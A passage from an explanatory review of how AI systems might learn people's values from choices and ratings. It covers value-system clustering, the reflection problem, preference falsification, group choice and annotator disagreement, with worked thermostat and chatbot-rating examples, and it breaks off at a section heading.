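An existing method that does not learn its own clusters scored 0.922 and 0.890 for representativeness on the same tests, so the improvement was clear for the firefighters but small for the drivers.

The method found at most six clusters for the drivers' 14 value systems, though it could have used up to 15. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that different weights often produce nearly the same preferences in these environments. If so, merging the value systems does little harm. But an average of 0.908 could also hide a few drivers whose preferences the clusters reproduce poorly. The average would be the same if the clusters reproduced 95% of the preferences of 26 drivers and only 36% of those of the other two. Anyone using such a method on real people should check how well it represents the people it fits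 worst, as well as the average.

### Swiss train passengers

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) applied an earlier version of the method to real choices, from a survey in which 388 people in Switzerland each chose between two train routes nine times. The three values were saving time, saving money and comfort. With so few choices per person, it is hard to avoid pooling data across people.

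A single set of weights for everyone reproduced 80.7% of the choices, and three clusters reproduced 84.5%, a gain of about one choice for every three passengers. More clusters will usually fit better even if the groups aren't real, so the improvement is weak evidence that the passengers fall into three types.

Facts that the system did not use for clustering provide better evidence. Business travellers made up 23% of the cluster that cared most about time, compared with 9% of all passengers. Shoppers made up 16% of the cluster that cared most about money, compared with 8% overall. The clusters therefore reflect something real about the passengers, but it may not be their values. Someone on a business trip may have a meeting to reach and an employer who pays the fare. The same person might choose the cheap route on a Saturday. The clusters may partly separate people by circumstances and position,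 to use the terms of the thermostat example.

### Do people agree on what a value means?

Both versions of the method assume that people nearly agree about what each value means. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that individuals can differ, but argue that many fields, such as medicine, have a near-consensus. They also point out that we need common meanings to compare people's weights, which is a good reason to want agreement but doesn't show that it exists.

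Neither study tests the assumption. The simulated firefighters and drivers all used the same true scores, so agreement was built in. In the train study, coherence was a perfect 1, but the passengers never said what they meant by comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues generated the comfort judgments themselves, counting a route as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains.

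In 28% of cases, a route was better on only one of these two points, and they let the system decide which route was more comfortable. With one set of weights for everyone, the system then put almost all the weight on comfort. They suggest it may have done so because it had chosen its comfort judgments to fit the passengers' choices. If so, "comfort" had partly come to mean whatever passengers tended to choose, and its weight was a poor measure of how much they cared about comfort in the ordinary sense.

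The firefighters' table shows how a real disagreement about meaning could lead the system to infer someone's values wrongly. Suppose one of the 15 thinks that evacuating people is fully professional, and would score it 1.0 instead of the group's 0.4. If this firefighter puts a weight of 0.9 on professionalism, evacuation gets a total of 1.0 and becomes their best action. But on the group's scores, evacuation is best only for someone whose weight on professionalism is below about 0.67, so the system would infer that this firefighter cares much less about professionalism than they do.

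Average coherence might not reveal the problem. If the dissenter disagreed with the group on a quarter of the questions about professionalism, the average coherence for that value would fall by only 1.7 percentage points, and in the simulation it was already 3.3 points below perfect when everyone agreed. Checking each person's coherence separately would reveal more and need no new data. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that future work let meanings vary between people. That would be more realistic, but it would again make it hard to tell a difference in meaning from a difference in weight.

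### Different goals or less consistent choices

People with identical goals may still act differently, because some choose more consistently than others. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) tries to separate differences in goals from differences in consistency. In its example, two shoppers want to reach the same electronics shop, but one walks straight there while the other keeps turning into side corridors. A method that assumes everyone is equally consistent may wrongly infer that they want different things.

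In the model, each person has one of K reward functions and one of H *temperatures*. The temperature is λ from the previous section, and a higher temperature makes choices more random. Any reward function can occur with any temperature, so two reward functions and three temperatures give six types of people. The system is not given each person's type or the number of types in advance.

A one-off choice between three thermostat settings shows how this can work. Suppose that one tenant's log-odds of choosing 20°C are 2 against 23°C and 1 against 17°C. A second tenant's are 1 and 0.5, half the first tenant's values, which is what we would expect from the same goal at twice the softmax temperature. A third tenant's are 1 and 2. Changing the softmax temperature scales both log-odds by the same factor, so it can't account for the difference between the first and third tenants, and the third must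 have a different goal.

The second tenant may instead care half as much about all the settings and be just as consistent as the first. Multiplying someone's rewards and temperature by the same number never changes their behaviour. To get a unique answer, Zhu and colleagues give every reward function the same overall size. This is only a convention, so a person who cares less about everything will still get the same description as a person who is more careless.

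They also require the rewards in each situation to average zero across the available actions. This rule, also a convention, removes the ambiguity about how good each situation is in itself. With both rules, they prove that sufficiently long records determine the reward functions, the temperatures, the number of each and how common each type is. Everyone must be equally patient, and the observer must know how patient they are and how actions change the situation.

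This can go wrong with the patient and impatient flatmates from the previous section. They share a reward function, but the patient one charges the heater on 69% of nights and the impatient one on 27%. A system that assumed they were equally patient would infer opposite goals for them. Even if it used the patient flatmate's true discount factor, it would still mistake patience for enjoyment of charging, because the second rule does not allow a warm room to be better than a cold one in itself.

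In simulations where the assumptions held, the method found the right numbers of reward functions and temperatures in 90 to 100% of runs, using 300 records of 1,000 steps each. When each record had only ten steps, adding more records improved the estimates of the reward functions but hardly helped to show which type any individual belonged to. A system can therefore learn from pooled records what types of people there are long before it can tell which type a particular person belongs to.

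The only real data were existing GPS records of 79 white storks, covering 140 autumn migrations. The best-fitting model had four reward functions and three temperatures. One reward function favoured flying south-west and was more common among young birds, while another favoured staying in the north and was more common among older ones. The proof doesn't cover these records, which averaged 74 daily moves. The length it shows to be sufficient is more than 500 years of daily positions for each migration, though shorter records may well be enough.

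The storks also show that a high temperature doesn't necessarily mean carelessness. Birds with higher temperatures took less direct routes, but they also tended to be further ahead. Zhu and colleagues connect this with earlier research in which storks at the front circled irregularly as they searched for rising air, while those behind watched them and flew more smoothly. The leaders' irregular flight may therefore be purposeful, and the followers may be more consistent partly because they copy the leaders. The model can't capture this because it treats each bird's path as independent of the others.

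## When members of a group influence one another

Most of the methods described so far treat each individual's behaviour as separate evidence. That assumption often fails, because people who live or work together watch one another and adjust what they do, as storks do when they follow a leader.

Influence among members can greatly reduce how much a large group reveals. Suppose an AI system wants to learn what temperature people in a city like, and records the thermostat settings of 100 tenants in one building. If any two tenants' settings have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of their average is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times what it would be for independent settings. The 100 tenants then provide only about as much information as nine independent people, and even a million tenants with the same correlation would provide no more than ten.

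A system that mistakes influence between group members for their values can become very confident in a false conclusion, which is a worse problem than losing precision. Kulveit's suggestion of observing five people together is open to the same mistake.

### The reflection problem

Suppose every tenant in two shared houses has a thermostat in their own room. Tenants in house A work from home for an average of two hours a day and set their thermostats to an average of 18°C. In house B, the averages are six hours and 22°C. People who sit at a desk all day need more heat, which could explain some of the gap. But tenants who work from home for exactly four hours choose 19°C in house A and 21°C in house B, so something about the house also affects the setting.

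| Explanation | Why four-hour tenants choose 19°C in house A and 21°C in house B |
|---|---|
| Imitation | Alone, they would choose 20°C. They settle halfway between that and the house average. |
| Similar people | People who feel the cold tend to move into house B. Each tenant would choose the same setting anywhere. |
| Shared surroundings | House B is draughty, so the same comfort takes 2°C more. |

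The economist Charles Manski called the difficulty of telling such explanations apart the *reflection problem*. A slightly simplified version of the model in Manski (1993), *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, is

y = a + bȳ + cz̄ + dz + e.

Here y is one tenant's setting and ȳ is the average setting in the house, while z is the tenant's hours at home and z̄ is the house average. The number b measures imitation, and c measures any direct effect of having flatmates at home, such as a front door that keeps opening. The term e includes whatever else the tenants of a house have in common, such as draughts or a dislike of cold.

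The trouble is that ȳ is itself an average of the tenants' choices. Averaging the equation over a house, solving for ȳ and substituting the answer gives

y = (a + e)/(1 − b) + [(bd + c)/(1 − b)]z̄ + dz.

Suppose many houses follow the pattern y = 16 + 0.5z̄ + 0.5z, as these two do. The observer learns that d = 0.5 and that (0.5b + c)/(1 − b) = 0.5. Imitation alone satisfies the second equation, with b = 0.5 and c = 0. So does no imitation, with b = 0 and c = 0.5, or a mixture, with b = 0.2 and c = 0.3. Both b and c could be zero if people who work at home tend to rent draughty houses, because e would then rise with z̄. Observing more tenants would not help the observer choose between these explanations. An observer who assumes that only imitation is at work will calculate that b is exactly 0.5, but the data do not favour that value over the others.

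Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compares this to watching a person and their mirror image move almost simultaneously. Someone who knew nothing about optics or human behaviour could watch any number of people and mirrors without learning whether the image causes the person's movements, reflects them, or whether both respond to something else.

The observer must also know who influences whom, because behaviour alone can't reveal which groups people compare themselves with. If the tenants are sorted by shoe size, each group's average setting will still predict its members' settings with a slope of exactly one, because the average is calculated from those same settings. An earlier version of the paper, Manski (1991), warns that a researcher could mistake this kind of result for evidence that people follow their group.

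The explanations lead to different predictions once something changes. Sealing the draughts in house B would lower its settings if draughts were the cause, but would do little otherwise. Manski gives the example of a new teaching method. Two models can fit pupils' earlier results equally well but predict different results under the new method.

### Conformity, hidden preferences and sanctions

Suppose imitation is the explanation, and each tenant chooses a setting halfway between their own preference and the house average. In house B, someone who would choose 26°C alone sets 24°C, and someone who would choose 18°C sets 20°C. An AI system that treated these settings as the tenants' own preferences would get the house average right but halve the differences within the house. The two houses would look more distinct than they are, and a method that clusters people by their values might mistake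 each house for a natural type of person.

This kind of conformity affects what people do, but asking them in private might still reveal what they want. The economist Timur Kuran studied cases where people also misreport their wishes. His book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, as quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, defines a *private preference* as what someone would express without social pressure, and a *public preference* as what they convey to others. *Preference falsification* means conveying a public preference that differs from the private one.

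In a hypothetical house, nine tenants all dislike a rule against turning on the heating before November. One would object only after at least one other person had, the next only after two others had, and so on up to nine. Nobody objects, so each tenant may believe that the others like the rule. An AI system that records what they say, however often, will infer unanimous support. Then a blunt tenth tenant moves in and complains. This prompts the first tenant to object, which prompts the second, and soon all ten are objecting, although nobody's private preference has changed.

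Kuran applied the idea to much larger groups. In a review of his book, the philosopher Loren Lomasky praises its analyses of the sudden collapse of Communist regimes in Eastern Europe and the centuries-long survival of the Indian caste system. An AI system could prolong such silence by announcing that everyone supports the rule.

Groups may also enforce a norm by punishing people who break it, and Manski mentions several economic models of this. If the threat of punishment deters everyone, an observer may never see anyone punished. Suppose five flatmates have their own heaters but split the bill equally. An extra evening of heating is worth £1 to the person who enjoys it and costs £3, of which that person pays only 60p. Each flatmate therefore gains 40p by switching on, but if all five do it, each pays £3 for £1 of comfort. They agree on a £1 fine, after which nobody uses extra heating and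 nobody is fined. An AI system that sees only the lack of extra heating may infer that the flatmates don't care about warmth.

Secret behaviour can mislead the system in the opposite direction. If one flatmate switches the heater on while the others are away, the system might conclude that this flatmate opposes the rule, even though they would vote to keep it because they lose £2 an evening without it. Their willingness to give up time and goodwill to enforce the fine would be better evidence that they support the rule, though they might be enforcing it because the others expect them to.

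### A cooking game

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) studied whether an AI agent could learn a group's altruism by watching its members play. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 110 identified as Latino and 190 as White. The experiment showed both a difference between the groups and the influence of one player on another.

The game was a simplified version of *Overcooked*. Two chefs worked in separate halves of a kitchen, and each earned 10 points for every onion soup they delivered within a 60-second round. Each soup needed three onions. The chef on the left had onions close to the stove, while the chef on the right had to walk much further to get them. The left-hand chef could help by putting an onion on a bridge between the two halves, but this left less time for their own cooking.

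Each participant played three rounds with a partner that was secretly a computer program. In Rounds 1 and 3 the participant had the easy side, and the partner called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. In Round 2 the participant had the hard side, and the partner passed onions to a random half of the participants but never to the other half.

In Round 1, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered (SD 0.28), and White participants shared 0.14 (SD 0.21). Oliveira and colleagues had expected Latino participants to share more because earlier research describes Latinos in the US as more collectivist. The difference was statistically significant only in Round 1. Participants who received help in Round 2 shared significantly more in Round 3 than in Round 1, while those who received none shared about as much as before.

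The agents learned only from Round 1. The researchers cut the records into 2,958 short episodes, each starting when a participant picked up an onion and ending when they put it in their own pot or on the bridge. Only 476 of these ended with sharing. Inverse reinforcement learning produced one reward function from the Latino participants' episodes and another from the White participants' episodes. The method starts with a guess at the rewards, trains an agent on them, compares the situations the agent and the people get into, and adjusts the rewards to reduce the difference. As reference points, one more agent learned only from the sharing episodes and another only from the selfish ones.

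Both groups' reward functions placed a high value on onions in one's own pot. If we call that value 1, the other player having an onion was worth 0.27 to the agent trained on Latino participants and 0.08 to the agent trained on White participants. The researchers compared the agents by dividing the average reward each assigned to a sharing episode by the average it assigned to a cooking episode. This *sharing ratio* was higher for the Latino-trained agent, and both agents' ratios fell between the two reference points.

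The researchers then tested the reward functions in six new kitchen layouts without further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more in two and about the same number in one. The Latino-trained agent had the higher sharing ratio in all six.

The last test used a different task, in which an agent started with 5 units of money and a poorer partner with 2. At each of 100 steps, both had to pay expenses of 1 or 2 units, and the agent could keep its money or donate one unit. Every so often the agent received a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units and the partner received 2. The agent earned a reward of 1 whenever it had money left and 0.27 or 0.08 whenever its partner did, and it was penalised if it ran out itself. The Latino-trained agent donated more often, and still did when the researchers changed the length of the game or the chance of high expenses.

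This last result is weaker than it looks. The researchers matched onions in the first game to money in the second by hand, and the two agents differed only in that one weight, so it was to be expected that the agent with the larger weight would be more generous. No people played the donation game, so the test can't show whether Latino and White participants would differ in it. Oliveira and colleagues suggest checking this, and mention earlier research in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the researcher framed it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

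### What a group average leaves out

The amounts the two groups shared in the cooking game overlapped a great deal. If sharing followed normal distributions with the reported averages and standard deviations, about 32% of White participants would share more than the average Latino participant, and about 36% of Latino participants would share less than the average White participant. A randomly picked Latino participant would share more than a randomly picked White participant about 61% of the time. These figures are rough because nobody can share fewer than zero onions, so the real distributions must be lopsided.

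Group membership accounted for only about 4% of the variation between participants. If an AI system predicted each person's sharing from their group's average, its typical error would be only 2% smaller than if it used a single average for everybody.

The average may not describe many individuals either. In both groups the standard deviation was larger than the average, which suggests that many people shared little or nothing and some shared a lot. An agent that learns one reward function per group models everyone in it as moderately generous.

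Some of the gap may also reflect gender rather than culture. Men made up 48% of the Latino participants but only 22% of the White ones. In Round 1, men shared more than women, and this difference was about twice the gap between the cultural groups. By a rough calculation, the gender imbalance could explain a third to a half of the raw gap. The cultural difference was still significant after Oliveira and colleagues controlled for gender, age and political orientation, but the agents learned from the unadjusted records.

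Because the agents learned from Round 1 alone, they also did not learn how people respond to being helped. Their reward functions assign a fixed value to the other player having an onion, but the participants' generosity depended partly on how a partner had treated them.

### Varying what people see others do

The random partner in Round 2 avoids the reflection problem. In an ordinary group, generous people may have generous partners because they copy each other, because they chose each other or because both live comfortably. Here the partner's behaviour depended on chance, so neither similar backgrounds nor shared surroundings can explain why participants who received help later shared more.

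The experiment doesn't show why they did. They may have felt grateful, decided that sharing was normal in this game, or noticed how useful an extra onion was. An AI system could therefore learn that help leads to more help without knowing whether anyone's values had changed.

A similar experiment could detect imitation in house B. Researchers would give a random half of the tenants warm jumpers that lower the temperature they would choose alone by 2°C, then check whether the other tenants also turn their thermostats down. If nobody imitates, tenants with jumpers turn theirs down by 2°C and the others do nothing. If everyone goes halfway towards the house average, that average falls by 1°C, so tenants with jumpers turn theirs down by 1.5°C and those without by 0.5°C.

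Manski concluded that research on social influence must rely partly on experiments and on what people say about their reasons, because evidence from behaviour alone is too weak. But researchers cannot assign people to a culture at random, so the gap between Latino and White participants could have several explanations. An AI system that experimented by varying what people see of their neighbours would also influence the behaviour it was trying to understand.

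### Modelling the mutual response

When experiments are impossible, an observer can model how each person responds to the others. This works better when the observer knows who can see whose choices. Suppose Ana can see Ben's thermostat and Ben can see Cal's, but Ana can't see Cal's. Cal starts working from home and turns up the heat, Ben partly follows, and then Ana partly follows Ben. If Cal's new schedule can affect Ana only through Ben, the observer can tell how strongly she follows Ben by comparing the size of her response with his.

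According to *Causal Peer Effect Analysis with Irreversible Decisions* (2025), influence is usually identifiable when the observer knows the network. But it may still be hard to estimate. *Empirical Challenges with Peers-of-Peers Instruments in the Linear-In-Means Model* (2026) shows that friends of friends may provide very little usable information, depending on the shape of the network.

Wang and Jadbabaie (2025), in *Weak Identification in Peer Effects Estimation*, found a related problem in networks where people have more and more connections as the network grows. If each person sees 100 others, the averages they see differ only about a tenth as much as individuals do, so everyone is responding to almost the same number. Standard estimates then become biased or improve only slowly with more data. Models that use the *total* of contacts' behaviour avoid this if some people have more contacts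 than others, but they are only a remedy if people actually respond to totals.

Even a correct estimate of influence may not show what people want. Tenants may turn up the heat when their housemates do because they dislike being different, or because a house holds warmth better when everyone heats their room, which makes heating more worthwhile. Economists call the first effect conformity and the second a spillover. *Quantile Peer Effect Models* (2025) notes that, in the standard model, an observer can distinguish conformity from spillover only if some people are isolated.

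In the thermostat example, each extra hour at home raises a tenant's own setting by 0.5°C in a shared house. If tenants conform, the extra hour raises the setting they would choose alone by 1°C, but the pull of the house average halves the effect. If there is a spillover instead, nothing dampens the effect, so it would also be 0.5°C for a tenant living alone. Comparing tenants who live alone with those who share would distinguish conformity from a spillover, if people who choose to live alone are otherwise similar.

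Timing is another clue, since someone who sets their thermostat first can't be copying those who set it later. But the observer has to know how long influence takes. Manski found that some researchers assumed people follow their contemporaries, others assumed a delay of a few years, and others a delay of a whole generation, typically without evidence.

### When only the joint choice is visible

Sometimes an observer can see only a group's combined behaviour. A household's shopping records, for example, show what its members bought but not who wanted what. Chiappori and Ekeland (2005), in *The Micro Economics of Group Behavior*, asked when an observer could still recover each member's preferences.

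They assumed that the group chooses *efficiently*, meaning that no other affordable choice would be better for one member without being worse for another. The group then acts as if it maximised a weighted sum of its members' utilities, where the weights reflect each member's power and may change with prices. The observer knows exactly what the group would buy at any prices.

We can't tell from a joint choice alone whether two people disagree mildly, or disagree more strongly but have more equal power. Suppose Ana and Ben spend a joint budget on shared heating and broadband. Ana wants 75% of it to go on heating and Ben wants 25%. If Ana has 70% of the power, they spend 60% on heating. They would also spend 60% if Ana wanted 81%, Ben wanted 19% and Ana had about 66% of the power.

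Chiappori and Ekeland prove this for preferences in general. Let U₁ and U₂ be the two members' utilities, and replace them with

V₁ = U₁ − 0.1U₂ and V₂ = U₂ − 0.1U₁.

Since U₁ = (V₁ + 0.1V₂)/0.99, and similarly for U₂, any change that raised both V₁ and V₂ would also raise both U₁ and U₂. A choice that was efficient for the original pair is therefore efficient for the new pair too. Any small enough number could replace 0.1, so infinitely many sets of preferences fit.

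The remedy is a mild condition. If each member uses at least one good that the others don't, such as a bus pass, the joint purchases generally determine everyone's preferences when the other goods are shared. Ben's bus pass contributes to U₂ but not to U₁, so V₁ would imply that Ana cares about it. The observer knows that she doesn't use it and can therefore rule out V₁. Exceptions arise only if power varies with prices in a very particular way. The published version of the paper, *The Microeconomics of Efficient Group Behavior* (Chiappori and Ekeland, 2009), requires only that each member has at least one good they *don't* use, which is easier to satisfy in groups of three or more.

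When members consume goods separately, the observer may not learn exactly how they divide the money, but can still work out who would gain or lose from a change in prices or income. It also helps to observe something that shifts power between members without changing their preferences or budget. Chiappori and Ekeland describe a study that used divorce law and the ratio of men to women for this purpose. Where the law and the ratio favoured women, women did less paid work and men did more.

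Without such information, an observer might treat the group as one person with one set of preferences. Chiappori and Ekeland (2011), in *New Developments in Aggregation Economics*, point to examples in which a reform makes this "representative consumer" better off and every real member worse off. An AI system that maximised the representative's utility could therefore harm the whole group while appearing to help it.

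The results about recovering preferences also depend on the group choosing efficiently, which real groups don't always do. Two flatmates might leave a heater running in an empty room because neither wants to be the one to give in and switch it off. An observer who assumed they chose efficiently would have to conclude that at least one of them wants the empty room heated.

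## What disagreement between people's ratings can mean

AI developers often ask people what they want instead of working it out from what they do. An *annotator* is a person who rates or compares AI outputs to supply training data, for example by reading two chatbot answers and picking the better one. Asking annotators avoids some of the problems with thermostats, because they all read the same words and can't copy one another if they work separately. They still disagree a lot, and a record of who picked what doesn't show why.

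### When one answer is right

The simplest explanation is that one answer is better and whoever picked the other made a mistake. If so, pooling people's judgements can work very well, as the French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785. His theorem, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), applies when one of two options is correct, every judge has the same chance of picking it, that chance is above one half, and the judges are right or wrong independently of each other. As the number of judges grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), the majority becomes more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

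Take five judges who are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right when three, four or all five of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.

The 10 and the 5 count the ways of choosing which three or four of the five judges are right. If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right 68% of the time, a majority of 25 is right 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right just 32% of the time, and adding judges lowers that percentage.

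*Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance* (Miller, 1996) checked this on 127 multiple-choice tests that Miller had given to students. The average student scored 62%. An imaginary student who always gave the most popular answer would have scored 87% and beaten the class average on every test. But on some questions, one tempting wrong answer attracted far more students than the other wrong answers, and it did so again when Miller reused the question with later classes.

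Judges who never meet can still make the same mistake, because they share evidence, language and ways of thinking. Suppose a quarter of the questions contain a misleading detail, and each judge is right 30% of the time on these and 70% of the time on the rest, which is 60% overall. The majority vote of a very large group would be right on almost all the ordinary questions and wrong on almost all the misleading ones, so it could never be right more than 75% of the time.

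### When the judges want different things

The theorem also applies only if a correct answer exists before anyone votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there may be no correct answer for judgements of taste, and that philosophers dispute whether there is one for moral judgements. Sometimes the question is ambiguous. An annotator asked to pick "the better answer" may not know whether that means better for them or for most users.

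Miller adapted the theorem to cases where the right option for one person is the wrong one for another. Let M be the share of people whom an option really suits, and let p be the chance that each person picks the option that suits them. The option can then expect a share of the vote equal to

pM + (1 − p)(1 − M).

Suppose short chatbot answers suit 60% of people, long ones suit the other 40%, and everyone picks the length that suits them 80% of the time. Short answers get 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of the vote. As the group grows, a majority for short answers becomes almost certain, just as in Condorcet's theorem. But this majority only shows which length suits more people, and long answers would still suit the other 40% however many people voted.

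The larger camp can even lose if its members are worse at recognising what suits them. If they pick correctly 60% of the time and the smaller camp does so 70% of the time, short answers, which suit the larger camp, are picked only 48% of the time.

An observer who sees a vote of 56% to 44% can't tell which kind of disagreement produced it. All three of these groups would vote the same way:

| People whom the short answer suits | Chance of picking what suits them | Vote for the short answer | Same choice if asked twice |
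|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 56% | 56% | 51% |
| 60% | 80% | 56% | 68% |
| 56% | 100% | 56% | 100% |

In the top row, everyone wants the same thing, and all of the disagreement comes from errors in their ratings. In the bottom row, nobody makes errors, and all of the disagreement comes from differences in what people want. The last column shows how asking people again could tell the groups apart, assuming their errors are independent each time.

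### Why annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Diverging Preferences*, 2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two large datasets of chatbot answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each compared by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as *diverging* if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, as did 24% in HelpSteer2. Some annotators strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

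The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | What annotators differed over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | What the request meant | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
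| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the chatbot is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Which of two refusals was better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in the chatbot's answers | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the annotators had to choose between an answer of 356 words and one of 53. Another user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the database in the first person, and the other imitated its command line.

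Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect people's individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. Over 75% involved factors such as style or an unclear request. But the standard reward models they tested (models trained on human judgements to score AI outputs) favoured one answer about as decisively when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

Many of these leanings come from differences in context or circumstances rather than values. Annotators who interpret a request differently are in effect answering different questions, and someone who prefers the less technical answer may just know less about the subject. Disagreements about safety are more likely to involve values, but they are a minority.

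The evidence against annotator error is also weaker than it looks. The "errors" in the table are the chatbot's, and the table has no category for an annotator who was tired or clicked the wrong button. The researchers assigned causes by examining the examples, so they could have mistaken a careless click on two responses of very different lengths for a disagreement about length. They also agreed only partly with one another. When three of them labelled the same 50 pairs from each dataset, their agreement on the exact set of causes was 0.59 for one dataset and 0.58 for the other, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

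### What a forced choice leaves out

Annotators who pick different answers may not disagree much. Suppose a chatbot is asked when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963 when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. If ten people find both dates acceptable, but seven slightly prefer 1957 and three slightly prefer 1963, they will vote seven to three when they have to choose one. The vote would be the same if seven people thought 1963 was wrong and three thought 1957 was wrong.

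This example comes from *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which reports a small study in Malaysia. The researchers wrote 107 prompts based on topics from Malaysian online discussions, such as whether a private company should use Malay, and had three AI models answer each one. Each prompt was judged by three of the 20 Malaysian participants, which produced 321 sets of ratings. Participants rated each answer as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. They weren't forced to choose between the answers and could accept all three or none.

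In 70% of these sets, the participant accepted more than one answer. For 79% of prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority of the three judges. A system that kept only the most widely accepted answer would have discarded other answers that most judges accepted. For the question about Malay, all three judges accepted a pragmatic answer about business needs, and two also accepted one that weighed national identity against private companies' habits.

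Chua and colleagues argue that a forced choice can therefore create the agreement it seems to measure, since there is always a winner. Their figure of 70% supports this because it comes directly from what individuals accepted. The figure of 79% is weaker support. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw, and if each rating had been random and independent, with a 65% chance of being "acceptable", about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The 79% is therefore evidence that participants were lenient, but not that they agreed about which answers were acceptable.

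Some of the answers were also similar. The researchers wanted one to agree, one to disagree and one to take a balanced view, but on sensitive topics the AI models often gave cautious answers. Accepting two cautious answers isn't strong evidence that someone accepts two different points of view. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, though the paper gives only a few examples.

### Describing a person's values from their ratings

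If disagreement is partly about values, an AI system might learn each annotator's values from their ratings. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write a short description of a person's values based on some of their ratings. A second language model then used this *value profile* to predict the person's ratings of other items. On whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine, for example, the second model gave "moral" a 92% probability when the profile stressed individual liberty, and "immoral" a 94% probability when it stressed the collective good.

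The researchers measured how much a profile reduces the second model's prediction error, as a share of the reduction from the person's actual ratings. For example, if the error is 1.00 with no information about the person, 0.80 with their ratings and 0.86 with only the profile, the profile keeps 0.14/0.20 = 70% of the useful information in the ratings. Across the four largest of their six datasets, the best profiles kept more than 70%.

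Five of the datasets also included demographic data, such as age or religion. In four of them, profiles predicted ratings better than all the demographic data combined. The exception was a survey of Americans' political opinions, where the demographic data included political affiliation.

The researchers also sorted people into groups that shared a profile. In the political survey, these groups largely matched liberals and conservatives, even though the system had no demographic data. In a dataset about offensive chatbot conversations, two profiles captured 60% of the useful information, and the four profiles in a related set were spread almost evenly across demographic groups. A system that adjusted its answers by age or nationality would have missed most of that disagreement.

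A profile can predict someone's ratings well and still describe their values wrongly. One of those two profiles included both "High tolerance for offensive language" and "Narrow definition of toxicity". Either would lead someone to rate fewer conversations as toxic, but while the first may be a value, the second is a view about what a word means. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values can fit the same ratings, and that the language model may produce one of them arbitrarily. They suggest letting people correct their own profiles, which is possible because the profiles are in plain English and could fix some of these mistakes.

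### Learning how far to trust each rater

Another approach keeps the assumption of a shared goal and tries to work out who is a reliable guide to it. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, developed a method that learns a score R for each option and a level of trust α for each rater. The probability that rater k prefers option i to option j is

P = σ(α_k(R_i − R_j)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

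If α is 1 for everyone, this is the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance of preferring one option over another rises with the difference between their scores. Suppose option i scores 2 points more than option j. A rater with α = 1 picks i 88% of the time, one with α = 0 picks at random, and one with α = −1 picks i only 12% of the time. A consistently wrong rater is as informative as a consistently right one if the system reverses their answers. This resembles an older result from research on juries, that the best voting rule for independent judges gives a negative weight to anyone who is right less than half the time.

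The system starts with equal trust in everyone and equal scores for all options, so the first scores it learns follow the majority. It then raises its trust in raters who agree with those scores and moves its trust in random raters towards zero. Its trust in raters who consistently disagree becomes negative.

This works well if most raters are reliable and share a goal. In simulations with three reliable raters and one who favoured the worse options, the method found the right scores in all 200 runs, with an average trust of about 0.84 in the reliable raters and −0.84 in the other. In a simulated robot-arm task with the same mix of raters, robots trained this way succeeded about 85% of the time, while robots trained with a standard method that gave all raters equal weight almost never did. The method could also learn from the answers of someone who had the rating scale upside down.

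But with one reliable rater and three adversaries, the system got the scores backwards every time. Reversing the sign of every score and every α leaves all the probabilities unchanged, much like the reversed explanation in Armstrong and Mindermann's work. Which version the system learns depends only on the initial majority.

Suppose that three annotators prefer short answers and a fourth sincerely prefers detailed ones. If the fourth is consistent, their ratings look just like those of the simulated adversary. The system learns a negative α for them and then treats each of their votes for a detailed answer as evidence that short answers are better. Random votes would count less against their preference. Because α measures only agreement with the learned scores, it can be the same for an honest dissenter as for a liar.

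Partial dissent causes a milder problem. When a simulated rater behaved like an adversary half the time and reliably otherwise, that rater's α ended up near zero or slightly positive. Because each person has a single α, someone who shares the group's views on half the topics and opposes them on the rest might have little influence on any topic. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing a dissenter's answers could override valid preferences where people legitimately hold different values. All their raters were simulated and designed to share a goal, so we can't tell from these experiments how often this would happen with real people.

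### Tests that separate the causes

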